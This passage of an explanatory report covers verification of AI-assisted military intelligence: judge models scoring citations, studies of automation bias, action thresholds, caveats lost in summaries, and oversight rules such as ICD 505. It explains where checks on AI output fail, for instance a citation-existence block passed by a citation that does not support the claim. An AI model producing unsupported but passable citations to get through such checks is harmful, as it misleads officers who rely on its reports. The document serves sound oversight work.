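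The benefit of a checklist is less clear. In the experiment on impossible statistics described earlier, a checklist helped GPT-5.4 but not Qwen 32B. Zhou, Sang and colleagues told models to name information only if their answer would change without it. This instruction left Qwen3-8B close to chance and lowered Qwen3-14B's score from 0.80 to 0.72. Both experiments tested models as readers or as reporters of their own reasoning, so they are indirect evidence about judges. A service could find out how much a checklist helps its own judge by having it score the same reports with and without the checklist, then comparing both sets of scores with those of trained human teams.

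Testers can also correct for a judge's known errors by giving it citations that they have deliberately broken. Suppose it accepts 95% of good citations and 40% of bad ones, then reports that 73% of a system's citations are good. The true share is

(0.73 − 0.40) / (0.95 − 0.40) = 60%

The correction assumes that the system's bad citations are about as hard to spot as the broken ones. A planted report can also mislead a judge that reads it, so the judge needs the tester's record of what is true.

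### What defence test authorities require

The US DoD's Manual 5000.101 (2024) sets policy and procedures for the operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Operational testing examines a system in realistic use, while developmental testing takes place as engineers build it. The manual and its parent document, DoD Instruction 5000.98 (2024), took effect on 9 December 2024. The instruction covers operational testing of systems the department acquires.

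Two DoD guidebooks from 2025 add non-binding advice on developmental testing. *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* says it is critical to test how people and machines work together and to test "calibrated trust", which means that users rely on a system as much as its performance justifies. The *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* includes adversarial and continuous testing among its methods.

A programme office could remove, copy and relabel reports during developmental testing, while engineers can still change the system. It could then use field decoys and a hostile team during operational testing, when real analysts read the tags. This scheme suits general-purpose chatbots less well, because a supplier can replace the underlying model after testing. A contract should therefore require the supplier to announce each change, so that the service can repeat at least the single-change tests before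 analysts use the new version.

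## What commanders and analysts do with the tags

Even an accurate tag improves a decision only if the reader notices it, interprets it correctly, and has a better option than following the tagged claim.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people can judge a model's answers from its explanations. In two experiments, 301 people read answers from three models that are now old and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. When the models gave their usual explanations, people's estimates separated right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.6. The models' internal probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78, so the models had useful information that their explanations did not convey.

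The researchers then varied the length of the models' explanations and whether they were worded as "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". People adjusted their trust to the wording, as they should. They also trusted longer explanations more, although the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Readers might therefore trust a claim about Site K more just because software has expanded it from one line to a page.

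Steyvers and colleagues estimated the effect of honest wording by keeping only the ratings where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In that subset, people's estimates of whether the model was right were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. But their own answers to multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. Most of them lacked specialist knowledge, and they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overrode the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

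An officer who doubts a claim about Site K usually has options that these people lacked, such as sending a drone or asking a linguist to check the transcript. Much of a tag's value depends on those options.

### Following advice and rejecting it

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its performance justifies, and *algorithm aversion* is the tendency to reject a machine's advice despite evidence that it is good. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) studied both with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly or fully obscured aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The adviser had a simple reliability label, either "extensive testing and training" or "still undergoing testing".

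The label had the least effect on the participants who most needed help, those who had failed every practice round. They switched answers after AI advice more than 25% of the time, at about the same rate whichever label they saw. Participants with perfect practice scores switched about 20% of the time when the AI was labeled as well tested and 16% when it was labeled as still in testing. People with little general trust in AI also paid less attention to the label.

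People who knew a little about AI relied on it most. Their estimated chance of switching answers after AI advice was 29%, compared with 19% for the least familiar and 22% for the most familiar. Switching isn't always a mistake, so Horowitz and Kahn also looked at whether people changed wrong answers to right ones or the reverse. Among participants who had done poorly during practice, the share of these changes that corrected a wrong answer rose from about 50% to nearly 70% with more background in AI. That suggests training could help, though people who know more about AI may differ in other ways.

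The experiment can't show whether an accurate label improves decisions. Horowitz and Kahn decided at random whether the advice was right, so the "well-tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other. The experiment also used members of the public, who had nothing at stake.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The cadets were less prone to automation bias than 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey, and their trust was better calibrated. The researchers had considered that officers might be more prone to the bias, because war rewards speed and few officers have technical training in AI.

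This is encouraging, but the researchers say they can't prove that military education was the reason. The public took the survey at least two years before the cadets, and many people gained experience with chatbots in between. Fewer than half of the cadets invited took part, and answering a 12-minute survey is very different from working a night in an operations centre. Kahn and colleagues also recount how the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian. If officers learn from tags only to doubt machines, they could make that kind of error more often.

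### What British officials wanted to know

For *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024), the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), part of Britain's Alan Turing Institute, asked people who use intelligence what they would need to know about AI's part in it. The Joint Intelligence Organisation and GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, commissioned the work. Between June 2023 and January 2024, the researchers held interviews and focus groups with 30 analysts and other officials. They also ran a tabletop exercise in which 16 senior officials received invented output from an AI classifier during a fictional threat to an election.

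The officials scrutinised the AI-based intelligence much more closely than they normally would other sources. They trusted it more to identify events than to explain causes, and they wanted corroboration from sources that a person could interpret. On its own, it could prompt an investigation but not high-stakes action. A minority asked for details such as how developers had trained the model. Those with technical knowledge led the conversation, which shut others out of parts of it. One participant admitted knowing "so little about AI" that making a decision felt impossible.

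Hughes and colleagues therefore recommend giving everyone a plain assessment, with technical details available on request. They also call for standard wording about AI's limits, guidance on when to mention AI, training for analysts and decision-makers, and short expert briefings before major decisions. Finally, they propose a formal accreditation scheme for the AI systems.

The study is good evidence of what senior officials ask for, but it didn't measure whether any form of tag led to better decisions. Hughes and colleagues also acknowledge that people may be more careful when researchers are watching. The study didn't cover battlefield decisions or enemy tampering, so its findings may not apply to an officer with ten minutes to decide about Site K.

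### Setting a threshold before the tag arrives

People in a hurry are likely to skip a tag they have to think about. According to the journalist Katrina Manson (cited in GZERO Media, 2026), the Maven Smart System could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 afterwards. She says the speed is eroding the ability to cross-check. Twenty people who did nothing but cross-check for 12 hours a day would have less than three minutes for each of 5,000 targets.

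One remedy is to decide in advance how much confidence each action needs. Let H be the harm from acting if the claim is false, and B the benefit of acting if it is true. Acting is better than not acting when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × H, so the threshold is

p = H / (H + B)

Suppose that routing aircraft around a real battery does 19 times as much good as a needless detour does harm. A detour is then worthwhile if the probability that the battery is real is above 5%. If striking the wrong site does nine times as much harm as destroying a real battery does good, the threshold for a strike is 90%. Staff who have agreed on these thresholds beforehand only have to compare the probability in the report with the relevant threshold.

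A better tag is worth having when it would move the estimate across a threshold for action. The image and the intercept gave 89% when the analyst ignored decoys and 44% after allowing for them. Either figure is high enough to justify a detour but too low to justify a strike, so correcting the tag would change neither decision. It would change the decision on an action with a 60% threshold, such as sending a jamming aircraft that other units also need.

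The arithmetic is sound if the values assigned to the harms are right, but commanders have to judge those values and may disagree about how to weigh a civilian's life against a pilot's. There seems to be no published experiment on whether preset thresholds help military staff under time pressure.

### Percentages that look too exact

A threshold can give small differences more importance than they deserve. With the informant's report added to the image and the intercept, the tag for Site K is 89%, one point below the 90% required for a strike. That figure assumes a 30% chance of staging. If the analyst had guessed 25%, the tag would be 90% and a strike would be allowed.

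A better display would be "89%, or 83% to 95% depending on the chance of decoys", where the range covers guesses for that chance from 50% down to 10%. An officer who must act immediately still needs the single figure. But the range shows that looking for decoys could change the decision, so an officer with a day to spare should use the day to look. In Friedman and Zeckhauser's experiment, officials became more willing to wait when they learned that an estimate could still change, which suggests that readers can use this kind of information. The experiment didn't test whether printing a range makes people take the middle number less literally.

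### Confidence raised to permit action

A fixed threshold also gives people a reason to inflate the tag. An analyst who believes there is an 86% chance of a battery, and is convinced that a strike is right, could get the strike approved by reporting 91%. Scoring the analyst's record would hardly discourage this, because the inflation raises the expected Brier score by only (0.91 − 0.86)² = 0.0025. One wrong outcome, which could happen to an honest analyst, adds hundreds of times as much.

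It would be more effective if the analyst who sets the tag didn't decide on the strike or, where possible, know the exact threshold for approving it. The software should keep the original figure and record who changed it and why. Auditors could then look for tags bunched just above the threshold. If a unit issues 40 tags of 90% to 92% and only five of 87% to 89%, somebody is probably rounding up to get approval.

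It is unclear how common such inflation would be. The Canadian forecasters whom Mandel and Barnes studied were underconfident, but no strike depended on their figures reaching a set threshold. Published tests of these safeguards also seem to be lacking.

### Caveats that disappear on the way up

Doubt can disappear when each headquarters shortens the report from the one below, as it can when programs summarise summaries. A 44% chance of a battery at Site K, with a warning about decoys, could reach the commander as "battery reported at Site K". Something similar happened at the highest level before the Iraq war. Hughes and colleagues cite the Butler Review of 2004, which found that key British judgments did not properly reflect the limits of the underlying intelligence.

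Their own scheme for AI deliberately removes detail at each stage. Analysts would reduce error rates, training data and other technical facts to two measures, the model's accuracy and its consistency over time. They would then combine these into one "statistical confidence" rating, which would feed into the usual probability word and confidence statement. A single rating makes sense for a minister with five minutes to read the assessment, but it hides whether the doubt is about the evidence or the model.

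The few sources the conclusion depends on should therefore appear first, beside the probability. Software can find them by removing each source in turn and recalculating the probability. The table shows the results for the version of Site K that includes the informant, with a 30% chance of staging.

| Removed from the calculation | Probability of a battery |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 89% |
| Intercept | 87% |
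| Image | 84% |
| Image and intercept together | 71% |
| Informant | 44% |

The informant should be listed first, because the case for a battery depends mostly on that person. Listing the sources in order of arrival would have put the satellite image first, and a picture is likely to get more attention than it deserves. The next line should say that the image and the intercept could both be part of the same deception. If each headquarters has to forward these two lines unchanged, its staff can shorten the rest.

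The support for this design is indirect. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, longer explanations raised people's trust without improving their judgment, which is a reason to keep the first screen short. The British officials' difficulties with technical detail are another. Neither study varied the order of sources.

### Warnings and blocked reports

When faults are rare, even accurate software can produce mostly false warnings. Suppose 2% of 5,000 claims a day have a serious fault, and the software flags 90% of the faulty claims and 10% of the sound ones. It will issue 90 correct warnings and 490 false ones each day. Staff who find that about five in six warnings are false will soon dismiss them unread, as commanders reportedly did with the alerts before Minab. Cutting the false alarm rate to 1% would leave 49 false warnings a day, and about two-thirds of all warnings would then be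 correct.

Software could also reserve its warnings for faults that might change a decision. An old image of Site K would trigger one only if the claim fell below the relevant threshold without that image. Other faults would stay in the full record. Participants in the CETaS study similarly said that labeling every minor use of AI could overload readers. One also worried that details about a tool could make decision-makers give it *more* weight. These are experienced people's opinions, and there seems to be little direct evidence on how many warnings a military staff can absorb.

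If the claim that would trigger a strike has no source attached, software could refuse to release the report instead of only showing a warning. This rule should apply only to claims the conclusion depends on, because otherwise a missing reference for a launcher's usual range could hold up an urgent message. The software also needs an emergency override, which should require a named officer to authorize it and should mark the report as unsourced on its first line.

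A block that checks only that a citation exists would be easy to get around. For the Chinese ship, a citation to the manifest would have passed. The check must therefore also cover whether the cited passage supports the claim, and the tests described earlier show that software still makes mistakes in judging this. A service should try the rule in exercises first and count both the bad reports it stops and the good ones it delays.

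### Can better tags make AI fit for this work?

Supporters of better tags can argue that readers will judge confidence even without a tag, using poor clues such as length, fluent writing and official formatting. A calibrated figure and a short list of sources are better clues, and a military service can check both against outcomes. Reed's proposal to attach numerical uncertainty to all military data follows the same reasoning. The argument is strongest for claims that somebody can later check, such as whether a vehicle is a launcher.

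Anthony Pfaff of the US Army War College thinks this approach covers too little of what commanders need. In *From Reliability to Fit* (Pfaff, 2026), he distinguishes puzzles, which have a right answer, from mysteries, which don't. Whether a battery is at Site K is a puzzle, while how best to respond to the enemy commander who put it there is closer to a mystery. Past results are a weak guide to whether the next plan deserves trust, because a failed plan may have been the best one available and a successful one may have rested on bad reasoning.

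Pfaff also draws on an argument by John Zerilli and colleagues that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop checking it. If a system is wrong 10% of the time and alert officers catch 80% of its errors, errors get through in 2% of cases. If a better system is wrong only 3% of the time but officers relax and catch only 20% of its errors, errors get through in 2.4% of cases. A more accurate tag on the system's output would not reveal this increase, because it comes from officers catching a smaller share of the errors.

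Pfaff's alternative is to judge how well the whole arrangement of people, machines and procedures fits its setting. A longer monograph, *Fighting with Data* (Pfaff, 2026), divides fit into three parts:

- **Representation:** whether the system presents relevant information accurately and intelligibly, including the limits of what it knows.
- **Inference:** whether people and machines together produce plausible explanations that agree with the evidence and are good enough to act on, given the commander's threshold.
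- **Output and adaptation:** whether decisions turn out well, and whether the staff and the system revise their views when conditions change.

Staff would score these qualities in every decision cycle and watch the trend. A falling score would be a sign that their picture of the battlefield was becoming less accurate, even if the model still passed its original tests.

Pfaff is right that a tag on a model can't describe the people using it, and the setting can also matter a lot, even for a puzzle. The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, says Maven could reportedly identify a tank about 60% of the time in good weather in 2024 but only 30% in snow. A single accuracy figure would have misled users in winter. A tag can include the weather, though, so the difference is a reason to make tags more specific as well as to look at fit.

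The division between puzzles and mysteries also allows more calibration than Pfaff suggests. The Canadian study scored the kind of forecasts about enemy behaviour and intent that he considers hard to verify. Recommended plans are harder to verify, since nobody can observe what would have happened under another plan.

Deception can also distort measures of fit. Some depend on scores from the staff who use the system and on feedback that an enemy can influence. If the enemy lets a strike on decoys look successful, the staff may conclude that their system fits its environment very well. The monograph proposes measures but does not show that units scoring well on them make better decisions. One of the measures is the display of uncertainty, so Pfaff's framework requires good confidence tags, along with much else.

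Others fear that tags make guesses look authoritative. The figure of 44% for Site K rests on a 30% chance of staging that nobody measured. A busy officer who sees it on a screen beside figures from tested sensors may treat them all as measurements. The Brennan Center warns that people are more likely to accept false analysis when a model makes it sound persuasive, and a precise percentage could add to the effect. Another Brennan Center publication, on the business of military AI, warns that officers who are supposed to verify AI-generated targets may defer to the machine instead. A tag could make that easier by giving them a number to cite afterwards.

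Removing the number would only hide the guess, so nobody could question it. It is safer to print the guess next to the result, with the name of the person who made it. If nobody will defend a figure, the display should show that the probability is unknown and list what would settle it.

### The rules as they stand

ODNI's directive on AI, ICD 505, holds intelligence personnel responsible for conclusions they reach with AI. They must be able to review, challenge and reject its output. Agencies must audit their AI periodically, keep testing it for unexpected changes and tell users how to report problems. Where relevant, they must design it so that staff can meet the existing standards for analysis and sourcing. Agencies can waive minimum risk practices, but normally have to report each waiver within three days.

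ICD 505 suggests a watermark as one way to give recipients the required notice of AI's involvement. As more reports involve AI, nearly all of them may carry that mark, and it would stop being informative. A note on what the AI did, such as "translated the recording" or "identified the cargo", would stay useful for longer. The directive has no rule that blocks reports with missing provenance, and it covers the intelligence community, not the armed forces as a whole.

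The Pentagon's main recent AI policy is the Artificial Intelligence Acceleration Strategy, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced in January 2026. Hindustan Times quotes a memo on the strategy that calls for giving three million military and civilian personnel access to leading AI models "at all classification levels". Hegseth promised to encourage experimentation and remove bureaucratic barriers. The department's tools include GenAI.mil, which The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* describes as a platform for tasks such as research and document formatting.

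Access to AI has spread more evenly than checks on its output. CNN, as relayed by TechRadar, reports that military organisations use different AI systems and vary in how they verify the output. An article in War on the Rocks says that a department memorandum ordered standardised testing methods. But the article argues that the department can't yet independently verify what its suppliers deliver, and that its policy now favours suppliers who impose fewer constraints on use.

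Standard tests of AI systems would help, but a tested system can still produce a false report. A common rule could also require that, before anyone acts on an AI-assisted claim, a person who didn't write the report opens the source passage and confirms that it supports the claim.
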